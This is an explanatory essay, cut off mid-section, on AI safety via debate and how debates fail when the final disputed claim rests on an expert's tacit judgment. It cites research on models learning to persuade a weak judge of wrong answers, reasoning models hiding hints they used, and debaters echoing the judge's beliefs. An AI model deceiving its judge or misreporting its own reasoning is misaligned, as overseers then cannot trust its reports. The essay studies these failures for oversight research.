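# When an AI debate turns on expert intuition or taste that the judge cannot check

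## How a debate reaches a step that only an expert can judge

AI safety via debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more than their overseers. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a judge, either a human or a weaker AI model, picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train systems on tasks that people cannot check directly.

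Debate is needed because of how developers train AI. They often ask people to rate what a system does, and then train the system to earn high ratings. This works as long as people can tell good from bad. Someone who could never steer a robot through a backflip can still see whether the backflip succeeded. A long scientific analysis is harder to judge, since its flaw may be too subtle for the reader to find. *Writeup*, a report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on debates that OpenAI ran between human players in 2019, compares this to hiring a physicist and paying by how good the answers look to a layperson, which rewards lazy and incorrect answers.

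Debate adds an opponent with the same expertise and a reason to expose the error. In its announcement of the 2018 paper *AI safety via debate*, OpenAI compared debate to expert witnesses arguing before a jury.

The problem has since become practical. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an AI agent that carries out a whole social science research project. Such a project involves many small decisions with several defensible options, and even an expert would struggle to judge the finished work directly. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that debate helps in training. The experimenters trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. Without an opponent, the model learned to persuade the judge to accept wrong answers. With a critic arguing against each solution,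 the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The experimenters chose mathematics because they could measure the effect against known answers. Open-ended research has no such answers, though they list it among the tasks that most need a method like debate.

### The rules of the game

In the 2018 paper's game, both debaters see the question and each states an answer. They take turns making brief statements up to a fixed limit, then the judge reads the exchange and names a winner. The reward is zero-sum. The judge's instructions can be as simple as favouring whoever said the most useful true thing. Debates matter mainly during training, because a system that has learned from many verdicts can answer without a debate.

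Debate depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If the claim holds, the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues treat it as an empirical question whose answer may differ between settings, and they offer one small piece of evidence. Their judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Given six random pixels, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, and each had to commit to a digit in advance, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. The dishonest debater could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them.

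A debate can be short even when the full case for an answer is enormous. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. This exchange is a single path through a huge tree of possible points and counterpoints, including others about beaches, flight times and hotel prices. But each debater chose its strongest reply at every turn, so if a better objection to Bali existed, the supporter of Alaska would have used it. The outcome of one well-played path is therefore evidence about the whole tree, much as an amateur can learn which of two Go masters is stronger by watching them play one game.

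Complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require, makes this idea precise. A judge limited to quick calculations can confirm on its own only answers that come with a short proof. If the same judge watches a debate between perfect players, it can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. As far as anyone knows, this class is far larger than the class of problems whose answers have short proofs.

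Counting prime numbers shows how a debate narrows to a single step. Suppose a debater states how many primes there are below some very large number. The opponent disputes the total, so the debater must also state how many lie in the lower half of the range, and subtraction gives the number in the upper half. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, and the opponent points to that half. They keep halving the disputed range until one number remains, which takes about thirty rounds for a range of a billion numbers. The judge only has to test whether that number is prime. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy. Their proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, which no real system has.

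### Recursion down to something simple

Recursion means replacing a disputed claim with smaller claims and continuing the debate on one of them. Under the rules Barnes and colleagues wrote, each debater backs its position with a few sub-claims, the other side objects to some of them, and the next round deals with one of these claims and the objection to it. The debate stops at the final claim, which the judge decides directly, and that decision settles the entire debate. In their miniature example, the dishonest debater says there are nine primes up to 20 and the honest one says eight. Two rounds later, they disagree only about whether there are two primes or one among the numbers from 6 to 10, which the judge can check by counting.

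Recursion is most valuable when the truth sounds wrong. One of the questions in the OpenAI experiments concerned an ice cube with a large air bubble inside, floating in water. When it melts, does the water level fall, stay the same or rise? A judge who pictures the air escaping may well expect the level to fall. In fact it stays the same, and an honest debater could defend that answer in three steps:

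1. A floating object pushes aside its own weight in water.
2. The air in the bubble weighs next to nothing, so a cube made of 90 grams of ice pushes aside 90 grams of water.
3. The cube melts into 90 grams of water, which exactly fills the space it had taken up.

The dishonest debater has to attack one of these claims. The judge can look up the rule about floating objects and the weight of air. The remaining claim is that 90 grams of water takes up as much room as 90 grams of water, which the judge can see is true without knowing any physics, so the judge abandons their first impression.

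Real debates were messier. In a version with an iceberg, a dishonest debater used "the iceberg" to mean sometimes the ice with its air and sometimes the ice alone, whichever suited the moment. Barnes and colleagues responded with a rule that lets a debater question an earlier copy of its opponent, which fixes the meaning. Another problem is obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a flaw that neither debater can locate. Still, the ice-cube question rests on claims that the judge can check, if the debaters can reach them.

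A judge can check a step without understanding every word in it. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute in category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. Both debaters accept that the "free functor" is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique. A judge who knows none of these terms can still see that the free functor must be unique. This is a checkable inference, a step that the judge can confirm from the premises or evidence shown.

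### A final claim that the judge cannot check

Suppose a lab trains a language model with a new method, and the model's score on a standard mathematics test rises by far more than anyone expected. The lab asks whether the gain is real. The judge understands how such tests work but has trained few models. Before the debate, the judge is 80% sure that the gain is real, because the team is competent and new methods sometimes succeed. The gain is actually an artefact. Some of the test problems had leaked into the training data with their answers, and the new method mostly gets the model to recall those answers.

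Judges can still correct an opening opinion of this kind during a debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it.

The early rounds go much as they did with the ice cube. The dishonest debater, who defends the gain as real, points out that the scoring program works and repeated runs gave the same result. The judge confirms both from the lab's records. The honest debater concedes them, since they are true and leaked answers would produce the same records. It then argues that the training curves, which plot the model's progress over time, have a particular shape, that curves of this shape come from leaked test data, and that the gain therefore does too.

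The judge can see the curve's shape on the screen, and the conclusion follows from the two premises. That leaves the middle statement, that a curve of this shape indicates a leak. Recursion ends there because the honest debater cannot derive the statement from anything simpler. It knows the statement is true because it has seen a great many training runs, and the ones that looked like this kept turning out to be leaks. When asked for a reason, it can only say that real improvement does not look like that. The dishonest debater replies that a truly good method would also produce an unusual curve, and that its opponent has given no argument. This reply is wrong in this case, but it sounds reasonable.

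The final claim here is a tacit judgment, which an expert makes from experience and cannot support with steps a non-expert could check. Research taste, the ability to judge before the results are known which questions, ideas or experiments are worth pursuing, raises the same difficulty.

Practitioners do read curves this way. Howard and Whitaker (2023), in *Can LLMs learn from a single example?*, were training a language model on science exam questions when they noticed highly unusual loss curves (plots of the model's error). They first suspected a bug, but later concluded that the model was memorising questions after seeing them once. They could tell from experience that something was odd well before they knew what it was, and their first explanation was wrong.

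The leaked-data example also has a close counterpart in published research. Several groups had reported that Qwen2.5, a family of Chinese language models, improved at mathematics even when training rewarded its answers at random. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that test problems had leaked into the training data. They showed one of the models the first 60% of each problem in a popular test, and it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases. A Llama model of similar size did so in 3.8%. On a newly released test, the Qwen model's rate was zero. A judge can follow this evidence without knowing how to read training curves, so a debate that could cite it would end in an inference the judge can check. The example assumes that nobody has run such a test yet, so the debate has to rely on the expert's reading of the curve.

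Experts also disagree about these cases. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found that random rewards could raise the scores of another model family too, on synthetically generated problems where leaked answers cannot be the whole explanation. An honest expert with long experience might therefore wrongly read a curve as evidence of a leak. The example assumes that the honest debater is right, but the judge doesn't know that, so some caution towards a bare "I have seen this before" is sensible.

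### Two ways of knowing

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano work from the hypothesis that there are broadly two ways to know something. A person or a model can reason step by step, as in logic or calculation, or can learn from data and generalise, as in recognising a pattern. They write that debate focuses on verifying the results of step-by-step reasoning. Unlike the reading of the training curve, the ice-cube answer comes from that kind of reasoning. They add that experts can be justifiably 90% confident in many more cases than they could support with a written argument whose every step a layperson could verify. One reason is that an expert may trust a concept because it has worked well in practice, without deriving it from simpler principles.

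In practice, the honest debater can't use the prime-counting method to defend a claim like "Curves of this shape come from leaked test data." The claim summarizes past cases, so in principle the debater could say how often the pattern held in the first half of those cases and how often in the second, and invite its opponent to challenge either figure, until they reached a single training run that the judge could inspect. Barnes considered this approach in a podcast interview with Filan (2021) and explained that a model that has learned a useful rule of thumb from its training keeps the intuition but no record of how the rule did on each example. Working through all the training data again whenever such a question came up would take far too much computation.

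The OpenAI group had already met a mild form of this problem when they tried a question about the strange behaviour of slinkies, the coiled spring toys. Videos show the behaviour clearly, but none of the debaters could find a convincing explanation for it. The group dropped the question, saying that they did not expect debate to work when a debater has evidence but cannot explain why something is true. That was reasonable for an early experiment, but it left this kind of knowledge untested. The slinky is also an easier case than the training curve, because the judge could at least have watched the video.

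In the most extreme case, both debaters have seen a coin that the judge never will, and Irving and colleagues observe that nobody can usefully debate whether it landed heads. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) accordingly includes, among its conditions for a good debate experiment, that the judge can check at least some facts. The leaked-data debate meets that condition, since the judge can check the scoring program, the repeated runs and the shape of the curve, but none of these facts decides the question.

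The mathematical theory of debate does not explain how a human judges the final claim. Li and colleagues note that all earlier theoretical work treats human judgment as a black box that takes in a question and gives out an answer. Their own protocol also recurses to a fixed depth and then hands the final claim to a human. The theorems cover how a debate reaches that claim, and they assume the human's answer is correct. The 2018 paper acknowledged this gap, warning that people routinely reason with complex concepts in ways they cannot formalise, and that debates about such concepts would be hard to hold.

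So it remains open whether any protocol can do better on a final claim of this kind than return the plausible answer, meaning the one the judge thought more likely before the debate began. In the lab's case, the protocol would have to move a judge who is 80% sure the gain is real towards concluding that it is an artefact. It would also have to do this in a way that a dishonest debater could not use equally well against a real gain, since a debater can assert "curves of this shape come from leaked test data" just as easily when it is false.

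## What makes a judgment tacit, and how much of it can be put into words

In the leaked-data debate, the honest debater reads the training curve correctly but cannot explain how. Whether a better protocol could help depends partly on why the debater cannot explain it. If the debater has a reason but has not stated it, more questions may bring it out. If the judgment does not break down into anything smaller, further rounds only use up the judge's time.

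### Why experts cannot say what they know

Modern discussion of tacit judgment starts with Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) recounts his opening example, a familiar face. Most people can pick one out among thousands but cannot explain how. A witness can convey some of this knowledge by assembling a likeness from the police Identikit, a stock of drawn noses, mouths and hairlines, but still has to recognise which nose is the right one. Recursion in a debate has the same problem when it reduces "this is the man" to "this is his nose", because a judge who never saw the man can check neither claim.

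Polanyi argued that a person relies on many clues while attending to the whole they form. Someone driving in a nail relies on the feel of the hammer in the palm but watches the nail. Attending to the clues can spoil the performance, as when a pianist falters because he starts to think about his fingers. Polanyi held that explicit knowledge also rests on tacit understanding, since somebody has to grasp and apply it, so he did not treat the two as separate stores of knowledge. The ice-cube debate, for example, ended with a claim that the judge simply saw was true.

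The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), sorted tacit knowledge by what prevents people from stating it. He called it relational when someone could state it but has not, perhaps because they are keeping it secret, assume everyone knows it, or don't realise it matters. Recursion can in principle split such knowledge into parts. Debate seems well suited to this because each debater gains by asking what the other has left out, but somebody has to think of the right question.

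Somatic tacit knowledge is held in a person's body and brain. Collins's usual example is balancing on a bicycle. Physicists can write down the mechanics, but riders don't use the equations, and nobody learns to ride by reading them. Recursion could in principle replace the skill with the calculation behind it, but someone would first have to discover that calculation, and the rider is no better placed to do so than anyone else. Much the same is true of a neural network that has learned to recognise a pattern.

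Riding the same bicycle through city traffic takes collective tacit knowledge, which belongs to a group and is learned by taking part in it. Traffic conventions differ between countries and keep shifting, so a rider has to learn them on the road. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, give an example from food safety. Inspectors who applied one written code to identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time, and having them review each other's work, rather than adding more rules, reduced the disagreement. Recursion works worst on this kind of knowledge because the smaller claims depend on the same shared practice as the original. "This kitchen is clean" splits into claims about surfaces and drains, but inspectors still need that practice to decide what counts as a clean drain. A debater can still offer evidence about the group,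 such as how its members voted, but this changes the question from whether the work is good to whether the group thinks it is.

### Laboratory skill, beauty and research taste

Collins had developed these ideas while studying physicists. In *The TEA Set* (1974) he followed laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser. None got one working from written sources alone. Those that succeeded had all been in contact with people who had already built one.

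Some of the knowledge that passed between the laboratories was simple. The leads from the capacitors had to be short, but early builders did not know that this mattered, and those who copied a working machine got it right without noticing. In a debate at that time over whether a laser built to the published design would fire, a dishonest debater who said yes would have sounded sensible. An honest one could only have answered that such lasers tended not to work unless the builder had visited another laboratory. Once someone had identified the length of the leads as the cause, a judge could follow the electrical engineering. Experimental intuition may therefore look impossible to break into parts only because nobody has yet found the relevant variable, and the same could be true of intuition about training curves.

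A sense of what fits is harder to convert this way. The philosopher Frank Sibley argued in *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959) that no list of non-aesthetic features is enough to establish that something is graceful or delicate. A vase with slender lines and pale colours may be delicate, or it may just be insipid. Critics point to the lines and colours to help other people see the quality for themselves. If Sibley is right, two debaters could agree on every line and colour of the vase and leave the judge no closer to a verdict on whether it is delicate.

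Mathematicians talk about proofs in similar terms. Henri Poincaré thought mathematical beauty was felt and almost impossible to put into words. G. H. Hardy, in *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940), named unexpectedness, inevitability and economy as marks of a beautiful proof. These words are informative. When Spangher and colleagues searched for written criteria that predict which answer a user of a mathematics forum will accept, one of the best described a brief, clear argument that feels inevitable. Programs that tested for correctness predicted acceptance barely better than chance. But a judge who cannot follow a proof cannot tell whether its steps are inevitable, and so cannot apply this criterion.

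Research taste combines all of these. A researcher who calls an experiment unpromising may know of unpublished failed attempts, may have a trained reaction to how the early data look, and may sense that the field will not care about the result. An opponent's questions could reveal the failed attempts, which the judge could then weigh. They would reveal much less about the reaction to the data, and even less about the sense of what the field will care about.

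### Finding an answer and supporting it

The best-known argument about intuition in this literature concerns Srinivasa Ramanujan, the Indian mathematician who produced nearly 3,900 results, many of them in flashes he could not explain. In one story, a friend read him a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of one house have the same sum as the numbers to its right, and the puzzle is to find that house's number and n. Ramanujan immediately gave a continued fraction, a kind of nested fraction, that solved the whole class of such problems. He said he knew the answer had to be a continued fraction, asked himself which one, and the answer came to him.

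In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, Zhu used Ramanujan's story to argue against HCH, an idealised scheme in which a person answers a hard question by passing parts of it to copies of themselves, who can do the same. Its supporters hoped that this tree of copies could come to know everything that an AI system knows. Zhu saw no reason to think that breaking reasoning down into words would reproduce the insights of a system that thinks like Ramanujan, since no mathematician after him has managed to think as he did. But Zhu conceded that spelled-out reasoning is enough to verify Ramanujan's results, most of which later mathematicians have proved.

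One reply to Zhu's post was that the people in the tree could study the system, work out how it reasons and then reason the same way. The person replying doubted that this would be quick, because taking apart an opaque method might take far more effort than running it, and might require new theory. A more modest option they mentioned was to treat any computation as suspect if the overseers cannot understand it within a set budget. That would be safer, but it would mean rejecting insights like Ramanujan's.

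A debate often needs only the part that Zhu conceded. The judge has to decide whether an answer is right, and if the answer can be tested, it doesn't matter how the debater found it. For example, on a street of 288 houses numbered from 1, the house numbers below 204 and those above it each add up to 20,706. Anyone who can add can confirm this without knowing how to find house 204.

A much harder example comes from December 2026, when Anthropic published a solution to the invariant subspace problem. In a space with finitely many dimensions, every linear transformation of complex vectors maps at least one line into itself. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space similarly maps some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself. The answer is no. The Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, in *¿Ha resuelto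 una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), describes how an internal Claude model found the counterexample on 14 November. Nine days earlier, the model had read a construction from an OpenAI result on a weaker question. OpenAI had kept the blocks of its operator separate, whereas Claude coupled copies of one block through small disturbances.

Nobody has to explain what made that change look promising, because the proof can be checked without knowing that. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument, and the company also released a version in Lean, a language in which a computer accepts a theorem only if each step follows from earlier ones. Expert opinion would have been a poor substitute for these checks. In 2013 two specialists announced a proof of the opposite answer and withdrew it after a gap was found, and in 2023 another well-known specialist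 posted a different proof of the same wrong answer.

People still had to judge whether the statement in Lean was the one mathematicians had in mind, which, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras points out, no machine confirms. Go Check Yourself checked this in *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026). The auditors traced every definition in the statement back to Lean's standard mathematical library and confirmed that the theorem concerns Hilbert spaces, not just the more general Banach spaces, where counterexamples had existed since the 1980s. They ran the proof through three separate checkers. They also deleted the requirement that the subspace be closed, and the altered proof failed, as it should. This work still requires expert reading, but an opponent could challenge it one small piece at a time.

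In both examples, someone found the answer by intuition, but something else supports it. The reading of the training curve differs only in that nobody has yet run the test that could replace it.

Many questions of research taste have no such test at the time when someone must answer them. Chuma and colleagues trace this point to a dispute between Polanyi and the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon. Polanyi thought that people must have a tacit sense of a solution before they can search for it. Simon replied that a search needs only a way to generate candidates and a test that recognises a good one. Systems that prove theorems support Simon on that point, but Chuma and colleagues observe that the preferences guiding the search stay in learned weights that nobody can put into words. Choosing which approach to work on for the next month depends on such preferences, and a proof checker can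 settle the choice only after someone has done the work.

In *Intuition*, an essay on whether people can break their thinking into parts, Rafael Harth takes the more radical view that intuition is not a special mode of thought. People cannot observe how their brains catch a ball or recall that 8 times 5 is 40, but they rarely call either intuition, because catching a ball seems too ordinary to need explaining and the multiplication is easy to justify. They use the word when they cannot explain a result afterwards. In Harth's view, all thinking rests on primitives, which are steps the brain carries out in ways the thinker cannot observe. Ramanujan had very large primitives, and a professional chess player has ones that turn a position directly into a sense of how promising it is. Developing new primitives usually takes talent and years of experience, so a debate mostly has to rely on those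 the judge already has.

This helps explain the difference between the ice-cube and training-curve arguments. Both end in something a person just sees, but the judge shares the primitive that the ice-cube argument ends in, while only the debater has the one for reading curves. Whether a final claim is tacit therefore depends on who is judging, and an engineer who had trained hundreds of models might find the claim about the curve obvious. Harth also describes primitives as indivisible only for the person using them, so an outsider might be able to break them down.

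### What outsiders have recovered

Chick sexing is a favourite example of a skill that nobody can explain. Egg producers want to separate male and female chicks within hours of hatching, and professional sexers sort about 1,000 birds an hour with more than 98% accuracy. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that in many cases the sexers say they have no idea how they decide. One said of a bird, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel."

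Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, found that much of the visual skill of sexing chicks can be explained on one sheet of paper. They watched and interviewed a man who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years. When they asked him to circle the part that mattered in a set of photographs, he circled a tiny bump called the bead. The researchers compared the beads and noticed that the males' were rounded outwards and the females' were flat or pointed. They showed him a sketch of the difference, and he agreed with it.

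They then tested 36 students and academics with no experience of chicks on 18 photographs of rare and difficult cases. Half of them spent about a minute reading instructions on where to find the bead and what shape to look for. Their accuracy rose from 60.5% to 84%. People who took the test twice without instructions did not improve. Five professionals, with an average of 24 years in the job, scored 72% on the same photographs. The instructed novices had also begun to make the professionals' mistakes, and the correlation between the two groups' accuracy across the photographs rose from 0.21 to 0.82.

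The instructions split "this chick is male" into two smaller claims, that this bump is the bead and that it bulges outwards, and a novice can check both on the photograph. None of the professionals remembered being shown a diagram that simple when they trained. But the experiment does not show that a minute's reading can replace a career of practice. Professionals find live birds easier to read than photographs, because they can press on the bead and watch it change shape, yet they still had to learn many rare types one by one. Handling the chick also takes skill.

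Horsey suspects that most judgments that feel like a single impression are built from separate cues, and cites reading as evidence. Fluent readers feel that they take in a word at a glance. But when experimenters asked people whether a word named a flower and then showed them "rows", many said yes, so they must have been turning the letters into sounds without noticing. An expert's sincere report that there is nothing to explain is therefore weak evidence that no explanation exists.

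When surgeons teach, they leave out much even of what they can explain. Researchers measure this with cognitive task analysis, in which they interview experts step by step about what they do and decide. One group used it to study colonoscopy and found relevant steps and decisions that all three of their experts had omitted from ordinary teaching. One surgeon had described only 26% of the steps and 38% of the decisions. Trainees seem to benefit once someone has written down the missing parts. *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery*, a meta-analysis, includes five studies in which trainees' knowledge of a procedure improved after training based on such interviews, although these studies had no comparison group.

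Most of these omissions are relational in Collins's sense, since the surgeons could supply the steps when someone asked. This is encouraging for debate, because a debater who has no argument at first may find one under patient questioning. The studies cannot show how much would still be left unsaid after such questioning, because their complete lists contain only what some expert eventually managed to say.

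### How much written criteria miss

Spangher and colleagues tried to measure that remainder. They collected 2.8 million texts from mathematics, coding, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humour, along with 317 million judgments that people had made about them in the ordinary course of things. They used these to build 42 prediction tasks, such as whether a paper won a prize, whether a program's maintainers accepted a code change, and whether readers upvoted a story.

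For each task they built three predictors. The first uses only programs, which might check whether a code change makes failing tests pass. The second adds written criteria, such as whether every inference in a proof is justified, and a language model applies them to each text. The third is a language model trained directly on the texts and on people's choices, so it can pick up patterns that nobody has described. The articulability gap is the part of the group's shared preferences that this trained model can predict but the written criteria cannot.

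The calculation uses a score called AUC, which is the chance that a predictor ranks a text people chose above one they did not. Guessing scores 0.5. The articulable share is then

(AUC with written criteria − 0.5) ÷ (AUC of the trained model − 0.5).

For upvotes on short stories posted to Reddit, the written criteria scored 0.665 and the trained model scored 0.792. Measured from a baseline of 0.5, the written criteria achieved about 57% of the trained model's gain (0.165 ÷ 0.292).

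This gap might only mean that the researchers had missed some good criteria, so they ran several automated searches for more. They estimated what was left to find with a method ecologists use to count unseen species, based on how often something new still turns up. Going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the score on the story task from 0.607 to 0.665, with an estimated ceiling of 0.668. They also looked for irrelevant cues the trained model might be using, such as the time of posting. Correcting for these lowered its score on the same task from 0.79 towards 0.73, which narrows the gap considerably but does not close it. Better prompts and stronger models to apply the criteria did not close it either.

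Written criteria captured at least 85% of shared preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humour, fiction and peer review. These figures are for whole fields, and single tasks vary more. In mathematics, the share that the criteria missed ranged from 8% to 26% across tasks. Surprisingly, criteria such as misdirection accounted for about 85% of what could be predicted about upvotes on jokes.

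Peer review, the field closest to research taste, had one of the largest gaps. The articulable share was 64% for prizes, 61% for acceptance and 58% for citations. The researchers also had the two predictors pick the most cited paper from a group. When the predictors disagreed and one was right, the trained model was right 4.4 times as often as the written criteria. The ratio was 2.1 to 1 for acceptance and 1.4 to 1 for accepted answers on the mathematics forum.

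Even when most of a judgment can be put into words, the small unstated part can decide a debate, because debates are about disputed cases, where the candidates may be close. On the mathematics forum, for example, written criteria had a smaller gap for accepted answers than for votes, but relying on them led to more wrong picks. These results also relied on a capable language model to apply the criteria. Two people who read texts with large gaps often named novelty as a common feature, and a judge can recognise novelty only after reading a lot of earlier work.

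Spangher and colleagues arrived at the gap by ruling out other explanations, and they state that they have not shown it to be tacit knowledge as a person holds it. They also did not separate somatic from collective tacit knowledge. The gap grows with the number of people taking part in a judgment, which fits Collins's account of collective knowledge, but they did not test that account directly. No expert in any of the fields wrote criteria for the study, so criteria from a good editor or referee might have narrowed the gap. Citations also measure attention, so a model that predicts them well may have learned what is fashionable, which would not help much in a debate over whether a result is true.

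### Reasons invented afterwards

Another hazard of asking experts for reasons is that people readily give reasons that had nothing to do with their decision. Nisbett and Wilson collected the classic evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, shoppers were asked to pick the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked why, they talked about the stockings, and nobody mentioned position. When the experimenters suggested that position might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it. Experts do something similar. Spangher and colleagues cite research in which scientific reviewers reach an overall verdict and then use the official criteria to justify it.

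Language models also give inaccurate accounts of how they reach their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to test questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned using the hint in about 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined the internal computation of a smaller Claude model as it added 36 and 59. The model estimated the rough total along one path and worked out the last digit along another. When asked how it got the answer, it described the standard method of carrying the one.

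An invented reason can be harmless. Harth gives the example of someone who feels sure that a conjecture is true and finds a proof two minutes later. The proof played no part in the original conviction, but it still supports the conjecture because anyone can check it. An invented reason without such independent support can do serious damage. Suppose the honest debater in the leaked-data case, pressed to explain itself, says that the curve drops too early. That sounds like something an expert would notice, but the debater was really responding to something else about the shape. The dishonest debater then produces a genuine improvement whose curve also dropped early. The judge sees the stated reason fail and concludes that the disputed gain is real, although nobody has refuted the honest debater's original judgment, which was correct.

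## Why the judge falls back on the more plausible answer

The honest debater could have skipped the invented reason and simply repeated that curves of this shape come from leaked test data, but the dishonest debater can assert the opposite just as firmly, and the judge cannot tell which of them is reporting real experience. If the judge has nothing else to go on, the best policy is to choose the more plausible answer every time, as though the debate had never happened. This conclusion comes from a short derivation, not an experiment, so it depends on the derivation's assumptions.

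### The derivation

Suppose the lab meets many cases like the leaked-data one, and the judge correctly believes before each debate that 80% of such gains are real. In every case, one debater must argue "real" and the other "artefact". Both know the truth, but they can say anything without penalty, and each cares only about winning the verdict. The judge sees no evidence beyond what they say. Experimenters often use similar incentives. Carro and colleagues, for example, gave each AI debater a statement to defend, told it that winning was the primary objective and forbade it to concede.

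The judge also needs a decision rule, which can be any method of getting from a debate to a verdict. It can include follow-up questions, extra rounds or the toss of a coin. The debaters learn during training how the rule works. The argument then goes as follows:

1. The rule depends only on what the debaters say, so the same exchange leads to the same verdict whether the gain is real or not.
2. Each debater can make the same speeches in both cases, because nothing stops it from saying something false.
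3. Each debater wants the same verdict in both cases. The one arguing "real" wants to win even when the gain is an artefact.
4. The two debaters therefore play exactly the same zero-sum game whichever answer is true.

Let *v* be the chance that the judge says "real" when both debaters argue as well as possible. The minimax theorem for finite zero-sum games guarantees that one debater can argue so that this chance is at least *v* against any opponent, and that the other can keep it to at most *v*. The game is the same whether or not the gain is real, so *v* is the same too, and the judge says "real" equally often in both cases.

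The judge is right in a fraction *v* of the real gains, which make up 80% of cases, and in a fraction 1 − *v* of the artefacts, which make up 20%:

accuracy = 0.8 × *v* + 0.2 × (1 − *v*) = 0.2 + 0.6 × *v*

Accuracy is highest when *v* is 1, so that the judge always says "real". It is then 80% overall, but 0% when the implausible answer is true. A judge can catch some artefacts by using a lower *v*, but will then reject real gains at the same rate.

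| How often the judge says "real" | Real gains judged correctly | Artefacts judged correctly | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Half the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Never | 0% | 100% | 20% |

Dishonest debaters can exploit even a rule that sounds sensible, such as deciding for "artefact" if its advocate describes at least three earlier training runs with the same curve that turned out to be leaks. They can make the runs up, so the advocate meets this standard whether or not it is honest. The judge ends up calling every gain an artefact and is right 20% of the time.

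Asking the judge for a probability instead of a verdict does not help. Suppose each debater's reward is the probability the judge ends up giving its side. By the same argument, the judge's average probability of "real" must be the same whether the gain is real or an artefact. But if a calibrated judge ever learned anything from a debate, that average would be higher for real gains. So a calibrated judge must still be at 80% after every debate.

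The simplest example is a coin flip that the judge never sees. If the coin lands heads 80% of the time, the judge should say heads and ignore both debaters. Irving and colleagues used this example to explain their method's condition that, when debaters reveal part of something too large for the judge to inspect, the revealed part "cannot be a lie". A pixel from a hidden image meets this condition, but a debater could lie about what it has learned from thousands of training runs.

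The same result appears in the mathematical model of debate in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019). In that model, the judge hears the arguments, runs one experiment on the world, and sets the rewards based on the dialogue and the experiment's outcome. If every experiment available to the judge would have the same outcome whether the gain is real or an artefact, the truth has no effect on the rewards, and the derivation applies.

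### Debaters who choose their own answers

In the game that Irving and colleagues proposed, the debaters choose their own answers and may both choose the same one, so neither has to lie. The researchers assigned sides only for their experiments, partly because human debaters might otherwise both tell the truth out of habit.

When debaters can choose which answer to defend, both may defend the false one, which cannot happen when they are assigned opposing sides. Suppose the judge picks the winner by tossing a coin. Each debater then wins half the time whatever it says, so it loses nothing by giving the true answer. If both do so, the lab gets the truth every time, but they have no more reason to do that than to both give the false answer. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) sets a stricter standard, under which a protocol succeeds only if every equilibrium leads to correct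 answers on almost all questions. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither debater can improve on alone. The coin-tossing judge fails this test because both debaters giving the false answer is also an equilibrium.

If the judge already has an opinion, the debaters are no longer indifferent about which answer to give. Suppose they disagree about whether a finding is real or an artefact, and the judge sides with "real" because it seems more plausible. The debater that says "artefact" loses, so both learn to say "real", and the lab ends up training two expert systems to repeat what its judge already believed.

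Truth-telling is also fragile when speakers are honest only because they are indifferent between answers. *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture notes (Wolitzky, 2024), points out that if a speaker does not care about the truth, any small preference for one response over another may determine what the speaker says. *Robust Communication* (Barton, 2022) shows that persuasion that relies on this indifference is fragile when speakers have slight private preferences, but can become robust if those preferences also depend slightly on the truth. A small preference for honesty might therefore be enough to keep speakers truthful.

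*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) measured language models' own beliefs before having them debate subjective questions. The models tended to prefer positions that matched the judge's persona over those that matched their own beliefs. Models might behave differently on factual questions, but a preference for pleasing the judge would push both debaters towards the answer the judge finds more plausible.

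### Cheap talk

Economists have studied this kind of problem since the early 1980s under the name "cheap talk", which means messages that take no effort or money to send and that the listener cannot verify. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analysed an informed adviser whose interests differ somewhat from the decision-maker's, and found that the adviser reveals only a range within which the truth lies.

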